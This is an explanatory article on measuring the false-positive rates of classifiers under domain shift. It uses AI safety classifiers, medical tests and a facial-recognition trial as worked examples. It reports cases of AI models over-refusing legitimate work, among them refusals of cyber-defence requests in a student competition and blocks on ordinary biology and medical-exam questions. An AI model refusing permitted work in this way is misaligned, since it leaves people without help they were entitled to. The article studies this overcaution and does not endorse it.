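# Measuring the False-Positive Rate of Learned Classifiers Under Domain Shift

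## What a false-positive rate is and why it changes with the data

A learned classifier is a program that sorts cases into two groups after training on examples that people have labelled. Email providers use classifiers to catch spam, hospitals to spot disease in scans, police forces to match faces, and AI companies to stop requests for help with weapons or hacking. All classifiers miss some of the cases they should catch and flag some harmless ones. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that a classifier flags. It depends as much on the incoming cases as on the classifier, so a rate measured on one collection of data often doesn't hold on another. Developers still tend to publish it as a single percentage. Domain shift is any difference between the data used to measure the rate and the data the classifier receives in use.

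### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

Most classifiers compute a score for each case, often a number between 0 and 1, and flag the case if the score is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of small safety classifiers for Polish text in which only the threshold calibration for crime changed between versions 1.0 and 1.1. In the smaller model, wrong flags fell from 1.20% to 0.63% of 3,000 real user prompts, while the share of harmful content caught on a benchmark of 520 toxic prompts fell from 70.2% to 55.7%. An FPR is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold.

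Each decision has one of four outcomes, and *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) gives their usual names. A true positive (TP) is a risky case that the classifier flags, and a false positive (FP) is a harmless case that it flags. A true negative (TN) is a harmless case that it lets pass, and a false negative (FN) is a risky case that it misses. "Positive" means the case is the kind the classifier looks for.

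Four ratios of these counts come up often in this subject. The last column gives their values for a messaging service that handles a million messages a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful messages and has an FPR of 0.1%.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all cases that are truly positive | (TP + FN) / all | 0.01% |
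| Flag rate | share of all cases that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly | (TP + FP) / all | 0.11% |
| False-positive rate | share of truly negative cases that the classifier flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.1% |
| Precision | share of flagged cases that are truly positive | TP / (TP + FP) | 8% |

The denominator of the FPR includes only truly negative cases. For an operator, the relevant ones are those the classifier will process in use, which make up its negative population. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags. Medical writers call the TPR "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value", and they report "specificity", which is one minus the FPR.

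### Why a low rate can still mean mostly false alarms

The 8% in the table is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. Of the million messages the service receives each day, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 90 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless messages, or about 1,000. Reviewers therefore open roughly 1,090 flagged messages a day, and only about one in twelve is harmful. For half of the flags to be right, with the same 90 caught, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.009%.

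The problem doesn't show up in accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right. This classifier is 99.9% accurate, and a program that flagged nothing would be 99.99% accurate.

The effect grows with scale. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) relays an example from work on collecting web text in rare languages. A classifier reaches 99% precision and 99% recall (another name for the TPR) on balanced test data, so it should find 9,900 of the 10,000 documents in a rare language. But if it runs on 100 billion web documents with an FPR of 0.01%, it also returns 10 million documents in other languages, and precision drops to about 0.1%. The balanced test results imply a higher FPR of 1%, which would give a billion false positives.

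Published false-positive rates sometimes use the wrong denominator. Wróbel and colleagues ran seven classifiers over 3,000 prompts, but annotators checked only the prompts that at least one classifier had flagged, so the number of truly negative prompts is unknown. The paper calculates its FPR by dividing wrong flags by all prompts instead of by truly negative ones, which equals the flag rate times one minus the precision. For the smaller Bielik Guard 1.1, that is 2.83% × (1 − 77.65%) = 0.63%. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, it is 10.77% × (1 − 13.62%) = 9.30%. The error is small here because harmful prompts were probably rare. If they made up 5% of the sample, Bielik Guard's FPR would be 0.67% instead of 0.63%. On a test set that was half harmful, the same calculation would give half the true FPR.

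### Three ways in which data can change

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) sorts changes in the data by which part of the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed.

Under **covariate shift**, some inputs become more or less common, but the correct label for a given input stays the same. For example, when Twitter raised the maximum length of a tweet from 140 to 280 characters in 2017, a classifier that detects favourable opinions of a politician would have received longer tweets, but the new limit did not change whether a given tweet was favourable.

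**Label shift** means that the base rate changes while positives and negatives each look the same as before. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting’s On the Application of ROC Analysis*, use an epidemic as their example. More patients are infected, but unless the disease mutates, the same proportions of infected patients have coughs and fevers. González and colleagues call this prior probability shift and list several other names for it, including target shift and global drift.

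**Concept shift** is a change in the correct label for the same input. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain patchy patterns on chest X-rays, which a radiologist might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

### Which of them move the false-positive rate

Write x for an input. The FPR is then a sum:

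FPR = sum, over every x that the classifier flags, of P(x | negative)

P(x | negative) is how often the input x occurs among truly negative cases. With the classifier and its threshold fixed, the false-positive rate can change only if the negative cases produce a different mix of inputs or if people change the definition of a negative case.

Pure label shift does neither, so the FPR stays the same. González and colleagues rely on this when they correct estimates of the base rate with error rates measured in advance. But precision does change. If harmful messages in the example become ten times as common, the classifier catches 900 of them a day and still raises about 1,000 false flags, so precision rises from 8% to 47% even though the classifier hasn't improved.

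Concept shift changes the FPR directly, because the correct label for the same input changes. For example, a classifier for bacterial pneumonia might flag patchy X-rays. If the correct label for those X-rays changes from positive to negative, the classifier's flags become false positives even though the images are identical.

Covariate shift usually moves it too, which can seem odd, since the correct answers have not changed. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, point out that the best possible classifier is in theory the same before and after such a shift. Its error rate need not be. If a classifier errs mainly on long tweets, and long tweets become commoner among the negatives, its FPR goes up. (González and colleagues note a borderline case in which positives and negatives never overlap. A mere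 change in base rate then fits the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift, and the FPR stays put.)

Researchers disagree about how often the base rate changes without anything else changing. Many assumed that the ROC curve, a plot of the TPR against the FPR as the threshold varies, stays the same whatever the base rate. Webb and Ting (2005) warned against this assumption in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*. Fawcett and Flach replied that it depends on whether the label causes the observable facts or the facts cause the label. In an epidemic, infection causes the symptoms, and more infection need not change how uninfected people look. In Webb and Ting's example, a golfer plays if the weather is pleasant and the diary is free, so the observable facts cause the label.

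In a hypothetical version of the golf case, half of all days are pleasant and the golfer is busy on half of all days, independently of the weather. A crude classifier predicts golf on every pleasant day. It is wrong on days that are pleasant but busy, which make up 25% of all days. There is no golf on 75% of days, so the FPR is 25/75, or 33%. In a summer with 80% pleasant days, 40% of days are pleasant but busy and 60% have no golf, so the FPR rises to 67%. The base rate of golf also rises, from 25% to 40%.

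Classifying harmful text seems closer to the golfer example than to the epidemic example. Annotators decide whether a message is harmful by reading it, so the content determines the label, and a rise in harmful messages will often come with a broader change in what people write about. González and colleagues concede that the condition for pure label shift is hard to meet or verify in practice.

Medical researchers have argued over the same assumption for decades. The primer *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as effectively stable and leaves the exceptions as an advanced topic. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, think they usually vary. Disease often lies on a continuum, and false positives come disproportionately from people just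 short of the cut-off or with a similar condition. For instance, a blood marker for heart failure may also be high in kidney failure. The evidence they cite is mixed. A review of 23 meta-analyses found a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about one in three.

In their hypothetical example, a family doctor reads two reports on a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and sore throats. One study compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and found an FPR of 3%. The other tested the general population and found an FPR of 8%, along with a lower sensitivity. At a base rate of 10%, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected based on the clinic figures, but a 50% chance based on the general-population figures. Orthopaedic patients are easy negatives for a test of throat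 infection, much as recipes and holiday plans are for a safety classifier.

### The mixture formula

Fawcett and Flach accept one part of Webb and Ting's warning without reservation. Legitimate customers of a mobile phone company include business users, teenagers and people who carry a phone only for emergencies, and a fraud detector may err at a different rate on each. If their proportions change, so does the FPR, even though no customer behaves differently. The arithmetic is a weighted average:

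FPR = sum, over kinds of negative case, of (share of that kind × FPR on that kind)

The shares are shares of the negative population, and they add up to one.

Suppose an AI company uses a classifier to detect hacking requests. Of the harmless requests it receives, 95% are ordinary ones, with an FPR of 0.05%, and 5% are legitimate security work, with an FPR of 5%. The overall FPR is 0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.30%. Security work makes up only 5% of the harmless requests but accounts for about five-sixths of the false positives. If the product becomes popular with security teams and their share of harmless requests rises to 20%, the overall FPR becomes 0.80 × 0.05% + 0.20 × 5% = 1.04%. The rate more than triples even though the classifier and its threshold haven't changed.

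Published averages often weight each test set by its size. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper on screening encrypted prompts, reports that Llama Guard wrongly rejected 11 of 805 prompts (1.37%) from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and 22 of 1,000 (2.20%) from OR-Bench, a set designed to provoke needless refusals. The paper's combined rate of 1.83% describes traffic in which 55% of harmless prompts are the kind found in OR-Bench. If 1% were, the combined rate would be about 1.4%. The difference would be larger if the rates on the two test sets were further apart.

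False-positive rates can differ widely from one kind of input to another. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, examined 2,390 requests to language models from a collegiate competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All of the requests were legitimate, and the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused none of the requests about log analysis, 18.9% of those about incident response, 34.3% of those about malware analysis and 43.8% of those about system hardening. These refusals came from the language models, not a separate classifier, but the overall rate is likewise an average of the category rates, weighted by the number of requests in each, so a team that asked only about log analysis would have seen no refusals.

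An average over all users is also a poor guide to what any one user experiences. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, security researchers complained that its classifiers blocked harmless work, including, in one case, reading a blog post (Bai, 2026, *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi*). Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set the filters to be conservative. The complaints don't measure how often this happened, and the overall rate could still be low. The same article gives Anthropic's estimate that a separate restriction, on frontier AI research and on copying models, affected about 0.03% of traffic. That is a flag rate over all users. If people doing such research sent 0.1% of the traffic, 30% of their requests could have been flagged.

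### Why one test figure cannot settle the rate in use

A false-positive rate measured on a test set is an average over the kinds of harmless case in that set, weighted by how common each kind is there, at one threshold and under one set of labels. To estimate the rate for a particular service, an operator needs the rate for each kind and that kind's share of the service's harmless traffic, neither of which can be recovered from a single percentage. The shares also differ between groups of users and change from month to month, and any kind of request missing from the test set has no measured rate.

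Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, found an extreme case of this with another Polish safety classifier. They tuned its thresholds on the benchmark of toxic prompts that Wróbel and colleagues had used, in which 97% of the prompts concern crime. On their test portion of that benchmark, a program that labels every input as crime and nothing else gets a micro F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall, of 0.910 out of 1. With the tuned thresholds, the classifier flagged crime on every safe input, an FPR of 100% for that category. The benchmark contains almost no safe text, so a good score on it was no evidence about false positives.

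## Deciding what counts as a false positive before testing

Two people can correctly test the same classifier on the same traffic and report false-positive rates that differ tenfold because they counted different things. Before looking at any results, a tester therefore has to write down what counts as one case, which harmless cases the rate covers, what makes a case harmless, what the threshold is, and which event counts as a flag.

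Anthropic's figures for the safety classifiers on its Claude models illustrate how much depends on these choices. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reported that classifiers trained to block chemical-weapons information raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported a flag rate of 0.05% for a later system, measured from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow run, in which a classifier scores live traffic without acting on it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it stated that the model's safeguards triggered "in less than 5% of sessions" on average.

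| Figure | Unit | Scope | Denominator | Event counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% rise | conversation | chemical weapons | 5,000 random conversations of free and Pro users | refusals with classifiers, minus refusals without |
| 0.05% | query | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | all queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the shadow run | refusals by the classifiers |
| under 5% | session | hacking, most biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model | all Fable 5 sessions | at least one switch to a weaker model |

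None of the three is a false-positive rate. Each denominator includes harmful requests, and each count includes flags that were right.

### The unit

If errors are independent, an FPR of 0.05% per message gives a harmless session of 40 messages a 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^40 = 2.0% chance of at least one flag. A user who sends 1,000 harmless messages a month has a 39% chance of at least one that month. Reviewers who open every flagged message need the rate per message, while someone whose work stops at the first flag needs the rate per session.

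Errors within a session are rarely independent, though. A student revising cell biology asks many similar questions, and a classifier that wrongly flags one will probably flag others. Clustering leaves the average number of flags per session unchanged, at 40 × 0.05% = 0.02, so fewer sessions contain any:

share of sessions flagged = messages per session × flag rate per message / average flags per flagged session

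If each flagged session contains five flags, the share of sessions flagged is 0.4%. If the classifier flags either all 40 messages in a session or none, the share is 0.05%. The 2% figure is therefore close to the maximum, and an operator can find the true share only by counting flagged sessions.

The product's design also affects how flags cluster. When a classifier on Claude Opus 5 or 5.5 triggers a switch, the app stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation, which prevents further flags on the stronger one. But if the user switches back, the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. The checks also cover files, memory and search results, so a single attached document could cause several flags.

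A longer reply also has more chances of a false positive, because Sharma and colleagues' output classifier computes a score at every token (a word or part of one) and stops the reply as soon as a score passes the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues trained a later classifier on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one high score would be less likely to stop a harmless reply.

With 40 queries per session, 0.05% of queries could mean 2% of sessions, which is much closer to "under 5% of sessions" than the hundredfold difference between the two percentages suggests. The Fable 5 classifiers also cover far more subjects.

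### The negative population

The Fable 5 figure is an average across all users and purposes. In July 2026, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues gave the model questions from eight biomedical benchmarks (*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, 2026). It refused 8.0% of one set of specialist questions with clinical images, 17.4% of MedQA questions, which are modelled on the US medical licensing exam, and 99.4% of RareBench questions, which ask for a diagnosis from a list of symptoms. GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused almost none of the text questions.

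Even a single exam can mix populations with very different refusal rates. On MedQA, 92.3% of the refused questions came from Step 1, the basic-science part, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones. Those shares imply that Fable 5 refused about 30% of Step 1 questions and 3% of the rest. The same classifier would therefore have very different refusal rates in a service for medical students and in one for practising doctors.

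Exam questions are harmless on almost any definition, so these refusal rates are closer to true false-positive rates than the company's own figures. But they only apply to people who send exam questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis used a broader set of economically useful tasks and saw Fable 5 switch to the weaker model on roughly 8% of them. Most of the tasks that triggered a switch were science questions.

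A tester should name the population as narrowly as the decision requires, for example "harmless biology questions from students", and draw the test cases from it. "Harmless requests" is too vague, because it lets whoever assembles the test set choose the mix of requests.

### The labelling rule

Measuring a false-positive rate also requires deciding which requests are harmless, which is often hard in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) sorts requests into four bands: clearly harmful, dual-use, safety margin, and clearly benign. A request is dual-use if the same answer could help a vaccine developer or a weapons maker. The safety margin contains requests that are very likely benign but that Anthropic blocks as a precaution.

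Anthropic blocks dual-use requests on purpose, so a flag on a vaccine developer's question is correct under its rule, though the developer would call it a false positive. Flags on requests in the safety margin are harder to categorize, because Anthropic describes them as false positives even though the classifier is working as designed.

Suppose a classifier flags 100 requests, of which 10 are clearly harmful, 50 dual-use, 30 in the safety margin and 10 clearly benign. The number of false positives is 10 if every intended block counts as correct, 40 if the safety margin counts as harmless, and 90 if only clearly harmful requests should be blocked. The denominator of the false-positive rate also changes, because each definition gives a different set of negatives.

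*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned test from June 2026, reports a false-positive rate of 36% because Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of 120 multiple-choice questions. Eleven of the 43 were among the 15 virology questions, where flags were expected under the test's design. Counting virology questions as positives lowers the rate to 32/105, or 30%.

Annotators will disagree about some cases under any rule. The tester can count those cases as harmless, count them as harmful, or publish the rate both ways. The tester should choose before seeing the classifier's decisions, since it is tempting to judge a borderline case harmful after seeing that the classifier flagged it.

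### The threshold

Suppose a tester scores 1,000 harmless messages and then sets the threshold just above the highest score. The measured FPR on those messages is necessarily zero, but the next harmless message from the same source still has, on average, about a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding it. The tester needs to freeze the threshold before measuring the FPR on new messages.

Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and chose the one that caught the most harmful requests within three limits. On WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, the FPR could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points over the unguarded system for multi-turn queries and could not exceed 5% for single-turn queries. On OR-Bench, the set designed to provoke needless refusals, it could rise by at most 5 points. They then measured the 0.38%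 on a separate sample of Claude conversations.

A threshold that gives a certain refusal rate on one dataset won't give exactly the same rate on another. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat in three systems that preceded their final one, and later recorded how much live traffic each system refused in its first week.

| System | What they set to 0.1% on WildChat | Model guarded in tests | Live traffic refused |
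|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | the system | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | the system | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | the second stage, run alone | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% |

All three systems refused less live traffic than the target, by factors of 1.4 to 2.8. Part of the gap for the cascade comes from its calibration. It refuses an exchange only if a first classifier passes it to a second, which then flags it, so its rate on WildChat may have been below 0.1%. The other two systems had the same target, but their live rates differ by a factor of nearly two. They differ in design, in the models they guarded and probably in their users, and the published figures aren't enough to separate these causes. WildChat gave the right order of magnitude here, but it might not for a service with more chemists among its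 users, and the live rate there might exceed the target.

The frozen threshold should come with a version and a date, because a company can change a classifier on its servers without renaming the model. Such a change can greatly affect the refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues' prototype refused about 44% of Claude traffic, while an improved version covering the same subject matter refused about 1.74%.

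### What a flag does

In a system with several stages, "flag" can refer to more than one event. In the December 2025 run, the first classifier passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Both are flag rates, but they differ by a factor of 110. The larger one determines computing costs, and the smaller one is the share of queries users would have seen refused.

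The consequence of a flag can also depend on how the model is accessed. In Anthropic's apps, a flag on Fable 5 normally means that a weaker model answers instead. Okonkwo and colleagues used the programming interface and recorded 1,945 refusals, with no sign of a switch to another model. A hospital's software would therefore get no answer where an app user would get a somewhat worse one. Vals AI, another testing firm, published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that accepted the weaker model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

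Refusals cause a further problem when a language model is itself the classifier. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs, had Claude models judge toxin sequences and harmless ones, and the models sometimes refused. Claude Sonnet 5's FPR is 0% if the tester leaves refusals out and 37.6% if they count as flags. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures are 1.5% and 8.0%. Sonnet 5's true-positive rate changes even more, from 2.4% with refusals left out to 83.2% with them counted as flags, because the model declined most of the toxin cases. An operator who would block a sequence after a refusal should count refusals as flags.

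### Why flag rates and refusal rates are not false-positive rates

The flag rate mixes right and wrong flags:

flag rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

The flag rate is an upper bound on the FPR when both are measured on the same traffic and in the same unit. The two are equal if the classifier does no better than chance, and the FPR is lower for any better classifier. For example, if 0.01% of queries were harmful and the classifier caught 90% of them, a flag rate of 0.05% would imply an FPR of 0.041%. The 0.05% figure is therefore useful even though nobody has published labels for the flagged queries, but an audit of those queries is needed to find out how far below it the FPR is.

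A refusal rate also includes refusals that the model would make without any classifier. Sharma and colleagues removed these by subtracting the refusals of an unguarded model. But this also leaves out flagged conversations that the model would have refused anyway, so the 0.38% rise may be smaller than the classifiers' flag rate.

The 0.38% rise is also imprecise, since it amounts to only 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues drew 95% error bars using a normal approximation, and Anthropic's accompanying post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the rise was not statistically significant. If the significance test used the same approximation, the interval is symmetric around 0.38% and includes zero, so it must also extend to at least 0.76%, twice the published figure.

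These differences affect how the figures compare. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, its summary of the later work, Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries" and an 87% drop from the 0.38%, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Anthropic's comparison also uses a rate per query for the new figure and an increase per conversation for the old one. If conversations averaged eight queries and errors were independent, 0.05% per query would be about 0.4% per conversation, and there would be no drop. A closer comparison is with Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of live traffic. The drop from that rate to 0.05% is about a third.

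### The 85% cut in biology fallbacks

In the August 2026 post, Anthropic reports that an update to Fable 5's biology classifier cut biology-related fallbacks (switches to a weaker model) by about 85% in its testing. The company had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday health questions, so most of the eliminated fallbacks were probably false positives. The post contains no false-positive rate or audited sample.

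Suppose 10 of every 100 fallbacks at launch were on requests that Anthropic still wants to block. After the update, 15 fallbacks remain. If the classifier still catches all 10, false positives have fallen from 90 to 5, or by 94%. If it now misses all 10, the drop is from 90 to 15, or 83%. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content, which makes the second case unlikely, but it gives no numbers.

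The share of biology queries still flagged after an 85% cut depends on the share flagged before it. If the launch classifier flagged nearly every biology query, roughly 15% would still be flagged. Some of those flags are correct under Anthropic's rule, so the FPR on biology questions could be well below 15%, but it could also be hundreds of times the 0.05% Anthropic reported for all queries to an earlier model. The share of Fable 5 sessions with a fallback would not drop by 85%, because the hacking and copying classifiers also cause fallbacks.

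Anthropic also rewrote the rules for which biology content is in scope, then retrained the classifier on data built from the new rules. Some requests that the old rules covered may now count as harmless. Flagging them would have been correct in June but a false positive in August, so part of the 85% may come from the change in rules. To separate that effect from changes in the classifier itself, Anthropic could label one sample of biology requests under the new rules and run both versions of the classifier on it.

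## Estimating the rate from a labelled sample

Suppose a tester has fixed the threshold, defined what counts as harmless and drawn 10,000 truly negative messages at random from the traffic of interest. The classifier flags 5 of them. The estimated FPR is 5/10,000, or 0.05%, but another 10,000 messages from the same traffic might have produced 2 flags or 9. The tester therefore needs a range of plausible values around the estimate, or at least an upper bound, calculated so that it would fall below the true rate in only a stated small fraction of repeated samples.

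The usual model gives every negative message the same probability p of a false flag, independently of the others, where p is the true FPR. The number of false positives X among n negatives then follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k messages out of n. If p is 0.05% and n is 10,000, a sample contains 5 false positives on average, but 12.5% of samples contain two or fewer and 7% contain nine or more. The binomial model assumes that the labels are correct and that the sample is drawn at random from the negative population.

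### Why the textbook interval fails near zero

Introductory courses teach a 95% interval that borrows the bell curve of the normal distribution:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(estimate × (1 − estimate) / n)

For 5 errors in 10,000 it runs from 0.006% to 0.094%. With three errors its lower limit is negative, which is impossible for a rate. With no errors its width is zero, as if the tester had proved the classifier perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out both defects. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve for large samples.)

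The interval also fails when it looks reasonable. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, meaning that it contains the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. If the true rate is 0.05%, the textbook interval from 10,000 negatives contains it only when the sample has between 3 and 11 errors, which happens 87% of the time. Nearly all the misses come from samples with too few errors, which make the classifier look better than it is. The upper limit falls below the true rate in 12.5% of samples instead of the intended 2.5%. At a true rate of 0.01%, 37% of samples contain no errors and coverage drops to 63%.

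Bowyer and colleagues accept the textbook interval for benchmarks with thousands of examples. In their simulations, which drew true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, its coverage was already 92.5% at 100 questions. False-positive rates are harder to estimate because the interval's accuracy depends on the number of errors, and these rates are so close to zero that a sample of 10,000 may contain only a handful. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) called the interval's coverage chaotic and warned that textbook rules about when it is safe "cannot be trusted".

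### The Clopper–Pearson and Wilson intervals

The Clopper–Pearson interval works directly with the binomial distribution. It contains every value of p under which the observed count x would not be surprisingly high or low, and its limits solve two equations:

P(X ≤ x, if p = upper limit) = 2.5%

P(X ≥ x, if p = lower limit) = 2.5%

Statistical software computes the confidence limits from the beta distribution. For x errors in n examples, the lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x). For 5 errors in 10,000, the interval runs from 0.016% to 0.117%, so the true rate could be a third of the estimate or more than twice as high.

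The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but changes the spread. The textbook formula computes the spread from the estimate, which makes it far too small when the sample happens to contain few errors. Wilson's method computes it separately for each candidate value of p and keeps the values that lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the estimate. This gives a quadratic equation, with the solution

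(e + z²/2n ± z × √(e(1 − e)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where e is the estimate and z is 1.96.

| Method | 5 errors in 10,000 | No errors in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook normal | 0.006% to 0.094% | 0% to 0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.016% to 0.117% | 0% to 0.037% |
| Wilson | 0.021% to 0.117% | 0% to 0.038% |

Statisticians disagree mildly about which of the two intervals to use. Clopper–Pearson coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the true rate, but the interval is often wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson. For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend either Wilson or the Jeffreys interval, which takes its limits from Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½). *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that Wilson and Jeffreys did best on simulated yes-or-no evaluation data and kept good coverage on real data.

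Those recommendations suit someone who wants a narrow interval that is right about 95% of the time on average. Someone who has to certify that a rate is below a limit cares mainly about the upper end and can use a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% risk there. If a sample of n negatives contains no errors, the one-sided Wilson bound is about 2.7/n and the Clopper–Pearson bound about 3.0/n. A classifier with a true rate just above 2.7/n would produce such a sample 6.7% of the time, so the Wilson bound would fall below the true rate more often than the intended 5%. The Clopper–Pearson bound keeps that risk at 5%, but certifying the same limit with it takes about 11% more error-free negatives.

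For 5 errors in 10,000, the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 0.105%. An operator with a limit of 0.1% could not claim with 95% confidence to have met it, even though the estimate is half the limit. With 4 errors, the bound would be 0.092%, and the operator could make that claim.

### When the sample contains no errors

The calculation becomes very simple for a sample without errors. The probability that n independent negatives all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

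(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n

Rounding 2.996 up gives the rule of three, an upper bound of 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use it for complications they had not yet seen, when the sample exceeds 30 patients. The bound is one-sided. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval has a higher upper limit, about 3.7/n, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side.

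Solving the same equation for n gives the number of negatives a tester needs. The last column shows how much larger that number is if the classifier flags one of them.

| Limit on the FPR | Negatives needed with no errors | Negatives needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

A limit ten times lower requires ten times as many negatives, so this testing becomes impractical for limits far below 0.01%.

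The error-free column gives the smallest sample that can pass, and a good classifier will often fail with it. If the limit is 0.1% and the true rate is 0.05%, a sample of 2,995 negatives is free of errors only 22% of the time. A larger sample can contain a few errors and still pass:

| Negatives tested | Most errors allowed for a 0.1% limit | Chance of passing if the true FPR is 0.05% | Chance of passing if it is 0.01% |
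|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 44% | over 99% |
| 20,000 | 12 | 79% | over 99% |
| 30,000 | 20 | 92% | over 99% |

The tester has to pick a row before starting. Someone who begins with 2,995 negatives and adds more each time the classifier fails gives it several chances to pass, which raises the total risk of approving a bad classifier above 5%.

A bound of 3/n is also easy to mistake for an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the rule is deliberately pessimistic and that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. Suppose a service receives ten kinds of harmless request in equal shares, and the classifier makes no errors on 299 of each. The bound for each kind is 1%, so the mixture formula gives 1% for the whole service. But treating the 2,990 requests as a single error-free sample gives a bound of 0.1%. The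 bound can also mislead when used to compare classifiers. A classifier with no errors in 300 negatives has a higher bound than one with 5 errors in 10,000 because its test was smaller.

### The facial-recognition trial at Holyhead

In November 2025 the UK Home Office's immigration enforcement arm tried live facial recognition at Holyhead, a Welsh port with ferries from Dublin. Software compared passengers' faces on camera with a watchlist and alerted officers to likely matches. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) lists eight deployments, with 7,512 faces and two alerts, neither of them incorrect. The Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy Document* set a target false alert rate of 0.1% or less.

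The Home Office divides false alerts by everyone who passes the camera, including people on the watchlist. Almost all passengers are presumably not on it, so the result is close to the FPR. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound is 3/7,512, or 0.04%. The trial therefore comfortably met the target, provided that the faces were independent and typical of later use.

The threshold raises no problem here because the Home Office fixed it at 0.64 before the Holyhead trial, which provided a fresh sample. It chose that value after the National Physical Laboratory, which had tested the police's system in 2022, found no false positives at 0.64 or above.

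The size of the watchlist matters more, because each extra entry is another chance of a false match. The watchlist held 1,942 people in the first deployment and about 4,870 in the other seven. In the laboratory's tests at a threshold of 0.60, the FPR rose almost in proportion to the watchlist's size, from 0.002% with 1,000 entries to 0.017% with 10,000. If this also holds at 0.64, the number of comparisons between a face and a watchlist entry is a better measure of the trial's size. The November deployments made about 30.6 million comparisons without a false alert, which implies an upper bound on the FPR of 0.098% for a watchlist of 10,000, just inside the target.

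The Home Office returned in February 2026 with a watchlist of 6,535 and recorded 2,752 more faces and no alerts. That sample alone could not show that the system met the target, since its upper bound on the FPR is 0.109%. Combining it with November's faces lowers the bound to 0.03%. The Irish Times' *Facial recognition trial on Dublin-Holyhead route scans thousands but finds no matches* (2026) treats the lack of matches as a reason to doubt the technology's effectiveness. A low FPR is compatible with that doubt and means little without a TPR, because a system that could not detect anyone would also raise no false alerts.

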